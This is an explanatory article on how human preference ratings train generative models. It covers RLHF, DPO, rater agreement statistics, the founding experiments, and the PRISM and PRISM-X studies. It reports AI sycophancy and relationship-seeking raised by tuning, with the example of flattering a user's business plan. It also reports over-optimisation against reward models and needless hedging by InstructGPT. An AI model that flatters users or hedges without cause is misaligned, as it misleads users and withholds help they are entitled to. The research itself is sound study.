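# Reliability of human preference ratings as training targets for generative models

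## How people's ratings become a training target

A generative model produces text, images or other output in response to a prompt. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text from the web and other large collections. This training makes them fluent, but it doesn't reward answers for being useful, accurate or polite. Developers therefore add further stages, together known as post-training, and people's opinions of the output have been one of the main sources of feedback. A person compares two answers and picks the better one, and the developer tunes the model towards the kind of answer that people pick. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

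A preference rating is a recorded judgement in the form of a choice, a ranking or a score. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls preference data a "proxy signal" because nobody has a formula for a good answer to an open question. The worry with any proxy is that it may differ from what it stands for. People might choose differently after checking the facts or thinking for longer. Experts might choose differently again, and what users do with an answer may not match what they say about it.

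### From one choice to a tuned model

In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert asks two models for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One writes tidy couplets, and the other writes a looser poem with a line about three-second memory. The request has no correct answer. If a rater picks the couplets, the training record holds the prompt $x$, the chosen response $y_w$ ($w$ for winner) and the rejected response $y_l$ ($l$ for loser).

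A single record is of little use, so developers collect many and use them to train a reward model to predict which output people prefer. The reward model is usually a language model that outputs a number instead of text. According to *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that reward models of any size did hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than 1,000 comparisons.

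The link between the number and the choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater chooses $y_w$ over $y_l$ is

$$\Pr(\text{rater picks } y_w) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

Here $d$ is the gap between the two scores. With equal scores the formula gives 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Scores of 11 and 10 give the same prediction as scores of 1 and 0 because only the gap matters, so a reward score means nothing by itself.

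Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to minimising this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model already scores the couplets 1 point above the other poem, the loss on this record is 0.31. If it scores them 1 point below, the loss is 1.31 and training adjusts the model more.

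Suppose that 100 people compare the two poems and 73 choose the couplets. The best-fitting gap is almost exactly 1. This result could arise in at least two ways. Perhaps 73 people firmly like couplets and 27 firmly don't, or perhaps all 100 are close to indifferent, with a slight lean toward couplets that leads 73 of them to choose the couplets that day. The fitted gap is the same in both cases, so the reward model can't distinguish between them.

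The record of a preference rating leaves out the rater's reasons and effort, so a choice made after ten minutes of checking sources counts the same as a click after four seconds. Most of the information about the rater's certainty is lost too. In some early RLHF work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from much better on one side to much better on the other. As Lambert notes, those marks were then reduced to a winner and a loser for training. The resulting single number has to cover accuracy, tone, length, format and taste, along with any influence the wording of the question had on the rater.

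The reward model then takes the raters' place. InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, set the pattern, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives its steps in order: fine-tuning on instructions, training a reward model on human feedback, and reinforcement learning with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In the last step the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO shifts the language model's weights a little so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The quantity that training tries to raise is the average of

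$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model under training gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before this stage began. The second term is a charge for drifting away from the starting point, and $\beta$ sets its rate. Developers include it because the reward model is an imperfect copy of the raters, and enough optimisation against it turns up answers that score well and that people dislike (over-optimisation).

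Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets rid of the separate reward model by a piece of algebra. For any reward function, the model that maximises the quantity above satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $c(x)$ cancels, and the loss becomes

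$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

With DPO, the developer can train the language model directly on the pairs, raising the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. This takes less compute than RLHF and is simpler to run, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists several methods derived from it. But RLHF and DPO depend on the quality of the ratings in much the same way. Both use the same chosen and rejected answers and assume the Bradley-Terry model, so careless clicks are a problem for both.

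### How developers collect the ratings

Raters may be crowdworkers who take small paid tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, contractors a data company hires and trains for longer projects, or the product's own users. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two answers side by side and asked which they prefer. Arena, a public website for comparing models, does the same but also lets users choose a tie. Many products have only thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Image generators often show several pictures and record which one the user selects.

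The form of the question also matters. Raters can score one output ("rate this from 1 to 5"), or they can compare several by choosing or ranking. *Bridging the Gap* reports that rankings tend to be easier to collect, and that giving a single score can be a difficult, ill-defined task. Most training uses comparisons, so the chosen answer is only better than the one beside it, and both may be wrong. An eight-point scale has no midpoint, so people with no preference have to pick a side, whereas a five-point scale lets them indicate a tie.

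Ratings also become less useful as models change, so developers keep buying new ones. Lambert stresses that ratings work best on outputs from the model in training or a close relative, because different models write differently. In his account, a small contract costs around $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and the buyer can expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches. Buyer and vendor first agree on long written instructions about what counts as better. Lambert also relays a question from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should rate the replies. Someone judging replies to their own prompt may favour the reply that agrees with them, which would train a model towards sycophancy. But having someone else rate the replies makes long conversations impractical to rate, since the rater has to choose a reply before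 the conversation can go on.

### Reliability, validity and considered judgement

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. For ratings, this means both whether one person gives the same answer twice and whether two people give the same answer. Agreement between people is much easier to measure but much harder to interpret, because two people can disagree about a poem without either being mistaken.

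The usual statistic for agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960. Say Ana and Ben each compare the same 100 pairs of answers:

| | Ben picks A | Ben picks B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana picks A | 35 | 15 |
| Ana picks B | 15 | 35 |

They agree on 70 pairs. But each picks A half the time, so two people flipping coins would agree on about 50. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

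$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.40$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction can be large. If Ana and Ben were instead marking single answers as acceptable or not, and each accepted 80 of 100, they would be expected to agree on 68 by chance. Agreement on 70 would then give a kappa of 0.06, so a percentage of agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how lopsided the answers were.

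Validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. Two raters who always pick the longer answer have a kappa of 1, but their ratings may be worthless as a measure of accuracy. *Bridging the Gap* points out that all the annotators in a larger group can agree on an item and be mistaken, or that vague instructions can lead them all to judge a slightly different question from the one the developer intended.

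Low reliability limits how valid ratings can be. Suppose a person gives the same answer on only 70% of repeated comparisons, and their errors on the two occasions are independent. Their ratings can then match any fixed standard at most about 82% of the time, because a higher match rate would make the two sets of answers agree more than 70% of the time.

One possible standard for a valid rating is the person's considered judgement, the verdict they would give with the relevant facts, enough time and their own standards in view. The phrase comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it in a 1951 paper on method in ethics and again in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls treated judgements as data for moral theory and set aside the less reliable ones, those that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. Principles of justice then had to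 fit the remaining judgements, and either could be revised until the two matched.

Philosophers have disputed the idea ever since. Richard Brandt objected that making convictions fit together adds nothing to their credibility if they started out as prejudices. Applying the idea to chatbot answers instead of justice raises a further problem, because someone has to decide which facts are relevant and how much time is enough, and those decisions can determine the verdict. Reflection may also create a preference where there was none. A rater who chose an answer without noticing that it cites a nonexistent court case would very probably reverse the choice on finding out, and it seems fair to call the first rating an error by their own standards. But an hour's thought about the two poems might lead the same reader to prefer either one, depending on which line they happened to dwell on.

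Considered judgement is hard to observe because it is what someone would say under conditions that rarely arise. A researcher can supply the facts, allow more time or ask again in a month, but each of these produces another rating, with its own wording and setting. The later rating may well be better, but there is no independent measure to check it against.

So developers train on what they can record, and there are three main candidates. Ordinary people's ratings come from the kind of person who will use the model and are fairly cheap to gather in bulk, so that some of the noise averages out. Expert ratings come from people with training in the relevant field, such as doctors judging medical answers, who can catch errors that others miss; they cost more, and experts may value different things from the people they judge for. The last candidate is users' behaviour. A user who copies an answer,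 comes back the next day or pays for a subscription leaves implicit feedback, which companies can read as a revealed preference without asking anybody anything. (A thumbs-up is still a rating, since the user is stating a view.)

### What part human ratings play now

In 2022 post-training centred on human comparisons. By 2026 they have several competitors. One is AI feedback, in which a language model does the comparing. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) presents it as an answer to the difficulty of scaling up human annotation. Another is the automatically checkable reward, for tasks such as mathematics and programming where software can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code. Open-ended tasks can use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how a language model scores the criteria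 one by one and combines the scores into a reward. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls training on checkable or rubric-graded tasks "a standard stage of post-training". *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists.

The chip company NVIDIA's unusually detailed reports on its Nemotron models show where human ratings still enter training. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company replaced the Bradley-Terry reward model with a generative one, a language model that reasons about two responses before scoring them, arguing that such models generalise better. The generative model still depended on human ratings, because it was rewarded during training for matching "ground-truth" rankings and helpfulness scores. Its training data were HelpSteer3 (NVIDIA's own human-annotated collection),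 part of a set of votes from Arena, and some synthetic safety examples. Three months later, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the same mixture. When several models learn from the same few public datasets, any quirk in those ratings can affect all of them.

NVIDIA's next reports limit human preference to a smaller part of training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds a reward model that can judge by written principles when a developer supplies them. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes training several specialist "teacher" models and then distilling them into one final model, which learns to imitate each teacher in that teacher's domain. One of these, the alignment teacher, learns mainly through RLHF, using data that includes newly collected preferences. Even there, the reward is an average of scores on separate rubrics, which come from comparisons with a fixed answer by another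 company's model. The alignment teacher handled 20% of the prompts in the first round of distillation and 30% in the second, which aimed partly at chat quality. These percentages don't measure its influence on the final model, and the main reinforcement learning stage before distillation also included some RLHF. Still, human preference in this recipe mostly governs how the model chats, with tests and checkers used for most of the rest.

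Other developers rely even less on new human labels. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, drops conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to check and has the model judge its own outputs using rubrics and "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe, keeps the name RLHF but uses no new human labels. It trains on prompts from a well-known human preference dataset without using the attached preferences, and scores responses with an off-the-shelf reward model. Any human judgement comes indirectly, through the data that went into that reward model.

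These cases come from developers that publish their methods, so they may not represent the industry. Lambert writes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that the balance of human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. Contracts with data vendors often forbid releasing the data. The companies with the most users disclose the least. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the model's text data in broad categories such as "synthetic data" and "human-generated text". In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the sections on training data and crowd workers together fit on one page.

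The instructions to raters are just as hard to obtain. OpenAI released its InstructGPT instructions in 2022 and later took them down; Lambert recovered a copy and hosts it. He points out that without the instructions and the data, outsiders cannot check whether raters did what the company asked, or whether the finished model reflects either. Most of what outsiders know about the quality of ratings comes from public datasets and researchers' own experiments, and it is unclear how closely the commercial data resemble these.

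## The case for training on ordinary people's ratings

Much of the case for training on ratings rests on a few published experiments, the earliest of which used simulated robots and video games. Supporters argue that people can often recognise a good result even when they can't produce or define one. Many also think a model's users should have a say in how it behaves, because they know what they want from it.

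*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. A programmer would have to define a good scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and the robot could satisfy a rough definition while making a mess. A robot can sometimes copy a human demonstration instead, but not if its body is nothing like a person's. Picking the better of two attempts takes much less skill than defining or demonstrating a good one. Similarly, most people could say which of two eulogies for a stranger they'd rather hear, even though few could write a good one.

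The argument about users' authority depends less on people being accurate judges. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) treat participation in training as a matter of justice, and argue that people have specialised knowledge of their own needs and those of their communities. A rater can easily be wrong about whether two drugs are safe together, but is much less likely to be wrong about wanting a shorter answer. A single rating can mix judgements of fact with preferences, and the user's authority covers only the preferences.

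### The founding experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the idea on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. The raters, mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm, read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. They picked the better clip, declared a tie or said they couldn't compare the two. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. A reward model learned from the answers while the agent, the program controlling the robot or playing the game, trained on the rewards the model predicted.

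These tasks already had programmed scores, which the researchers hid from the agent and later used to measure its performance. This is a better check than agreement between raters. On the robotics tasks, an agent trained on 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the real score. Human comparisons worked somewhat less well than error-free ones generated from the score, and on some tasks were only half as efficient. The Atari results, with 5,500 human comparisons per game, were mixed. In *Q\*bert*, the agent never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing. In the racing game *Enduro*, it outperformed the same kind of agent trained on the score, because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car.

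In the best-known result, 900 comparisons made in under an hour taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips repeatedly and land upright, although nobody had a formula for a backflip. The researchers did the rating themselves. Ratings were also cheap. Christiano and colleagues put the labour for 5,000 comparisons at about $36 at the US minimum wage, whereas Lambert gives $500,000 for a small contract today.

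Summaries have no objective score to check ratings against. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 65,000 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts, most of which were about relationships. Raters first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean without seeing the post, which helped expose ambiguities. The researchers then trained a reward model and used PPO to tune language models against it. Raters preferred summaries from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model about ten times the size, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

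Some of the improvement came from length, since the tuned models wrote longer summaries. After correcting for length, raters still preferred the larger, 6.7-billion-parameter tuned model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, roughly 5 points less than before. The experiment also supports the claim that quality is hard to write down as a formula. ROUGE, a standard automatic measure based on word overlap with a reference summary, matched raters' preferences about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation-trained models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on the tuned model's better summaries.

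Raters agreed on 72% of comparisons in the training data. On a subset that the researchers also judged, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Agreement among researchers rose to about 95% after they discussed the comparisons. Some of this increase may come from people deferring to a confident colleague, but it also suggests that much of the disagreement arose because one person noticed something another had missed.

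Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters because, in an earlier OpenAI project, raters had favoured summaries that copied sentences from the source, and the resulting model pleased them more than it pleased the researchers. The new raters practised on comparisons the researchers had already judged and could ask them questions in a shared chat room, and the weakest performers were dismissed. The project's success shows that people without special expertise can learn to apply someone else's standard fairly well, but it is weaker evidence that people's untrained preferences are a good target.

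InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to many kinds of instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. The contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. They preferred the tuned 175-billion-parameter model to GPT-3, the untuned model of the same size, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the tuned models made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

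Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which is a kappa of roughly 0.45 if they chose each side about equally often. A separate group, who had produced no training data and taken no screening test, agreed with each other slightly more often and preferred the tuned models at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and the choices of the remaining group with 69.6%. They had therefore learned preferences that generalize beyond particular raters, although all the raters came from the same vendors.

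InstructGPT offers weaker support for the argument about users' authority, because the contractors were mostly judging answers to other people's prompts. They had to guess what the customer wanted, usually without knowing where the answer would appear. OpenAI also instructed them to reward humility about uncertain matters. When someone asked the trained model what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction partly caused such hedging, and they acknowledge that the model follows the researchers' preferences as well as the contractors'.

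Researchers have moved beyond small teams of contractors, and some now record who gave each rating. Most early public datasets had no stable identifier for each rater, so nobody could tell whether a disagreement came from noise or from two people consistently wanting different things. PRISM, released in 2024, included these identifiers. Community Alignment, a newer dataset, has about 233,000 comparisons from representative samples in five countries. Many researchers have instead replaced human raters with language models that simulate users.

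### Why noisy ratings can still work

If two people agree on only 73% of comparisons, and each comparison has a right answer, at least one of them is wrong more than a quarter of the time. The usual reply is that mistakes cancel out. Suppose each rater picks the better answer with probability $a = 0.65$, and their errors are independent, so that one rater's mistake makes another's no more likely. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

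$$a^3 + 3a^2(1-a) = 0.275 + 0.444 \approx 0.72$$

By the same calculation, a majority of five raters is right about 76% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 94%. The Marquis de Condorcet made this argument about juries in 1785.

Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. This is close to the gain expected if people make errors independently. If raters and researchers are also equally accurate and every comparison is equally hard, 72% agreement implies that each person is right about 83% of the time, and a majority of three should match a researcher about 78% of the time. But "right" here can only mean the answer that raters and researchers tend to agree on, so a mistake common to both groups would count as accurate.

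Both OpenAI projects bought only one rating for most comparisons and relied on the reward model to average out the errors. A careless click on one pair of summaries matters little if raters made the opposite choice on hundreds of similar pairs. Even doubtful ratings carried some information. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the ratings that people had marked as low-confidence, the reward model got worse, and leaving out the raters with poor agreement didn't help either.

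Some algebra shows why random mistakes do limited harm. Let $p$ be the probability that a rater would choose answer A over answer B without any slips, and suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the recorded choices flip at random. The probability that the record shows A is then

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, $1-2\varepsilon$ is positive, so $p'$ is on the same side of one half as $p$ and the better answer still wins more often. Putting $p'$ back into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the gap that the reward model would learn from unlimited data on that pair:

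| True score gap | Gap learned with 10% flips | Gap learned with 30% flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 0.81 |

Flipped ratings shrink the gaps between answers, large gaps most, but keep the gaps in the same order. With several answers, the ranking also stays the same if every pair is compared equally often. The fitted scores then rank answers by total wins, and flips pull all the totals towards the middle without changing their order. Flips do increase the amount of data needed. For nearly even choices, the number of ratings needed to detect a preference grows with $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of ratings flipped. That is about 1.6 times as many ratings at 10% flips and 6 times at 30%.

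Christiano and colleagues built a correction of this kind into their reward model by assuming that raters answered at random 10% of the time. A random answer is right half the time, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5%. On most of the Atari games, training on human ratings worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, training on the same number of error-free comparisons, and often about as well as training on 40% fewer error-free comparisons. This is roughly what we would expect if noise mainly reduces the amount of useful data, although the researchers also blame inconsistency between contractors and uneven working hours.

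The argument depends heavily on raters making independent mistakes. Suppose all raters judge the same 65% of comparisons correctly and fall for the same confident falsehoods in the other 35%. A majority vote is then right 65% of the time, whether there are three raters or three thousand. Mistakes can also follow a pattern. If raters make more mistakes when the better answer is shorter, the reward model may learn to rank long answers higher, and more ratings will only reinforce this bias.

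### PRISM and the question of whose ratings

Averaging also assumes that one answer is better. When people want different things, the majority's choice shows only which answer is more popular. PRISM was an attempt to measure how much this matters. In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They chose their own topics, with instructions to discuss their values in some conversations, a controversial subject in others and anything they liked in the rest.

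In PRISM, each opening prompt received up to four replies from different models. The participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it, then continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. The researchers gave no guidance on what made a reply good, and told the models to stay under 50 words so that length would matter less. Unlike the InstructGPT contractors, the participants rated answers to their own questions, so PRISM fits the argument about users' authority much more closely.

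Model rankings varied considerably with the type of conversation and where participants lived. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects and badly in unguided conversation, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite. Mistral-7b gained seven places among participants in Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 lost four in the United States. OpenAI's GPT models ranked much lower than they did on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), where users ask more about coding and other practical tasks. One group's ratings on one mix of topics may therefore be a poor guide to another group's ratings.

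Kirk and colleagues also simulated what would happen if a small panel picked one model for everyone. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the wider population rated poorly. All-male US panels made worse choices for the whole population than representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white participants appeared to do slightly better than representative ones on the population average, but their choices left non-white participants worse off, which the average alone would not show.

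No model won a majority. In the US sample, the most popular one was the favourite in 45% of the opening turns where it appeared, usually against three others. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that no single model will satisfy everybody. But 45% is well above the 25% expected by chance with four models, and a model can receive fewer than half the first choices while still beating each rival head to head. Each choice also depended on a single reply, which may have been unusually good or bad for that model. PRISM does show that a developer who tunes one model to average ratings will disappoint many people on any given question.

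In the survey, most participants rated factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness as highly important, with averages between 86 and 89 out of 100. But the importance they gave a quality correlated only weakly with how much they later said it had mattered when they chose a reply. The attempt at diversity also had limits, as participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

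### PRISM-X: the same people two years later

In September 2025, 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, returned to judge models tuned on the ratings they and others had given (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, *PRISM-X*, 2026). The study is an unusually direct test of the case for ratings because the people who supplied the training data also judged the resulting models.

Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which. The base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already preference-tuned. The pooled model was the base model after DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings. The individual model was trained with a variant of DPO that also learned a short numerical code for each participant, and it received that code before every prompt. The prompted model had no extra tuning but received a written description of the participant, either basic demographics or a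 fuller profile that GPT-4o compiled from their PRISM data.

The study had four rounds, each on a different kind of topic. Three repeated the PRISM instructions, and the fourth, on emotional wellbeing, was new. In each round, a participant typed one prompt, saw four replies and picked a favourite. They then chatted with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, scored them from 0 to 100 and named the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription, from nothing to $10.

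| Model | Share of first-reply choices | Score compared with base | Weekly price compared with base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | | |
| Prompted with a profile | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 |

Both tuned models beat the base model on all these measures, and the advantage held on emotional wellbeing as well as the familiar topics. The advantage was moderate, with fitted odds of 1.46 to 1 that participants would choose the individual model's first reply over the base model's, or about a 59% chance in a head-to-head comparison. Still, training on ratings from 2023 produced models that participants preferred to one Meta had already tuned on other people's preferences.

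Tailoring to the individual added little. The individual model scored 1.5 points higher than the pooled one, and the difference in how often participants ranked each first could be due to chance. Pooling ratings from people who want contradictory things did not produce a compromise that suited nobody, which Kirk and colleagues had thought might happen. One explanation is that people's preferences about replies overlap more than their opinions do. Another is that the pooled model did some tailoring by topic, since it could learn what the people who ask a certain kind of question tend to like. The poor result for the prompted model is weak evidence about personalised prompts in leading products, because the researchers used small models and did not try to optimise the prompts.

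Participants' stated priorities had also stayed fairly steady. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, even though the share using language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. People may be inclined to agree with their past selves when shown their own words, but only 47% edited the text when given the chance, and most edits were small.

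Single judgements were less consistent. Kirk and colleagues turned each participant's scores into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person gave in the same round. The top choice matched only 68.8% of the time. Participants gave both responses about the same conversations in one sitting, so the figure doesn't include changes of mind from one day to the next. Repeated ratings of identical items are a stricter test. Near-ties would explain some of the mismatches, since the models weren't far apart.

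Scores and willingness to pay identified the same top model in 72.3% of cases. These explicit judgements agreed with participants' behaviour only about 30 to 39% of the time, compared with about 25% expected by chance. The behavioural measures were which model a participant spoke to first after the opening replies and how much they wrote to each one. Neither is a very convincing sign of preference when participants have to try all four models, so the low agreement could be due to poor behavioural measures as much as to poor ratings. The agreement between scores and willingness to pay isn't strong support for the ratings either, because both came from the same person minutes apart and a bias that affected one would probably affect the other.

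The experiment does give a reason to keep asking people. The researchers had GPT-4o simulate each participant from their PRISM profile. It identified the person's favourite model 40.1% of the time when given transcripts of that person's conversations, and only 32.3% when it held its own. It recovered the overall ranking of the models quite well, so simulated users may be adequate for rough comparisons, but they are poor substitutes when a developer wants to know what a particular person prefers.

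The tuned models may have been popular partly because their replies were longer. Their first replies were 71 characters longer on average than those of the untuned models, and each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. After adjustment for length, the individual model kept a significant lead over the base model, but the pooled model lost much of its lead.

Kirk and colleagues then had another language model grade the replies for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10. Tuning had raised sycophancy by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (the tendency to act as a friend and not a tool) by 0.63, and specificity (concrete and tailored content) by 0.46. With length and the other traits held constant, an extra point of specificity went with a preference score 4.9 points higher, against 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying each increase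 by the matching preference difference gives about 2.2 points of preference for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. These are correlations, so the split is rough. On this estimate, the largest part of the gain came from specificity, which most users would endorse on reflection, but nearly as much came from sycophancy and relationship-seeking together.

A user may well want a friendly chatbot, and calling every such preference a mistake would be patronising. But participants judged each model after a few minutes, in sessions that averaged 52 minutes, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment did not measure later effects. Someone who enjoys hearing that their business plan is excellent will probably rate the conversation highly at the time. Their rating will already be in the training data by the time they have spent their savings on the plan and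 may feel differently.

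## The case that many ratings record no settled preference

Averaging reduces random mistakes, but it can't supply a preference that raters never had. A rater with no view on which of two replies is better still has to give an answer, and that answer goes into the training data with all the others. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should find out whether ratings are preferences at all before working out how to combine them. They worry most about judgements of value, such as whether a reply is harmful or politically neutral. They draw on about sixty years of research into how people answer questions.

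### Opinions that people make up as they answer

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews in which the same Americans had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Many people changed sides between interviews. If their opinions had drifted gradually, answers from two years apart should have matched better than answers from four years apart, but they matched about equally well. Converse concluded that some people held stable opinions, while many of the rest were answering more or less at random. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues cite later surveys in which adding a "don't know" option greatly changed the results.

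Christopher Achen, another political scientist, objected in 1975 that the questions were vague, and that people with steady opinions can give inconsistent answers to vague questions. The same could be true of ratings, since someone may know what they like and still be unsure what counts as "helpful".

Psychologists found a different kind of instability in people who did care about the answer. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied choices between bets with nearly the same average payoff. One bet might offer a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other a one-in-three chance of winning $16 and a two-in-three chance of losing $2. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. People seem to focus on the amounts of money when naming a price and on the chance of winning when choosing. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same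 reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, so carelessness from having nothing at stake doesn't fully explain them.

Slovic described such preferences as constructed, meaning that people form them as they answer, from whatever the question brings to mind. Wording alone can change the result. People choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. Similarly, a rater might choose reply A in a direct comparison but score reply B higher when rating each separately, and it would be hard to say which was the real preference.

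Asking raters to explain their choices may not help much. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, people chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts that they preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position, and they gave reasons based on differences they thought they saw. A developer can show replies in random order so that position favours neither, but a rating that depends on position still carries no information about quality.

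### Three ways to get 73%

A vote of 73 to 27 for reply A over reply B could mean that everyone leans mildly towards A, or that 73 people firmly want A and 27 firmly want B. It could also mean that 46 people always choose A while the other 54 choose at random and split evenly, giving A another 27 votes.

| What the raters are like | Two different people agree | One person gives the same answer twice | Someone who chose B chooses B again |
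| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone leans mildly to A | 61% | 61% | 27% |
| 73% firmly want A, 27% firmly want B | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| 46% always choose A, 54% toss a coin | 61% | 73% | 50% |

Let $q$ be the probability that a particular person chooses A, and let $p$ be the average of $q$ over everyone, here 0.73. If people don't remember their first answer, then

$$\Pr(\text{same answer twice}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

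where $\mathrm{Var}(q)$ is the variance of $q$, a measure of how much people differ from one another. For two different people the last term drops out, leaving 61% whatever the raters are like. Agreement between raters, the figure that developers usually publish, therefore can't distinguish between these cases. Asking each person twice can. (Real groups are probably mixtures of all three, and working out the mixture would take more than one repeat.)

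If everyone mildly prefers A, the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters well. The developer can train the model gently towards A, and few users will mind if they sometimes get B. If the raters are split into two groups with firm preferences, training towards A lets down the same 27% every time, and buying more ratings won't help them. They need a model that adapts to them or gives them a choice. If 54% are choosing at random, everyone with an opinion prefers A. The developer should leave out the random ratings or give them less weight, and would waste its time trying to personalise the model for the 27% who chose B.

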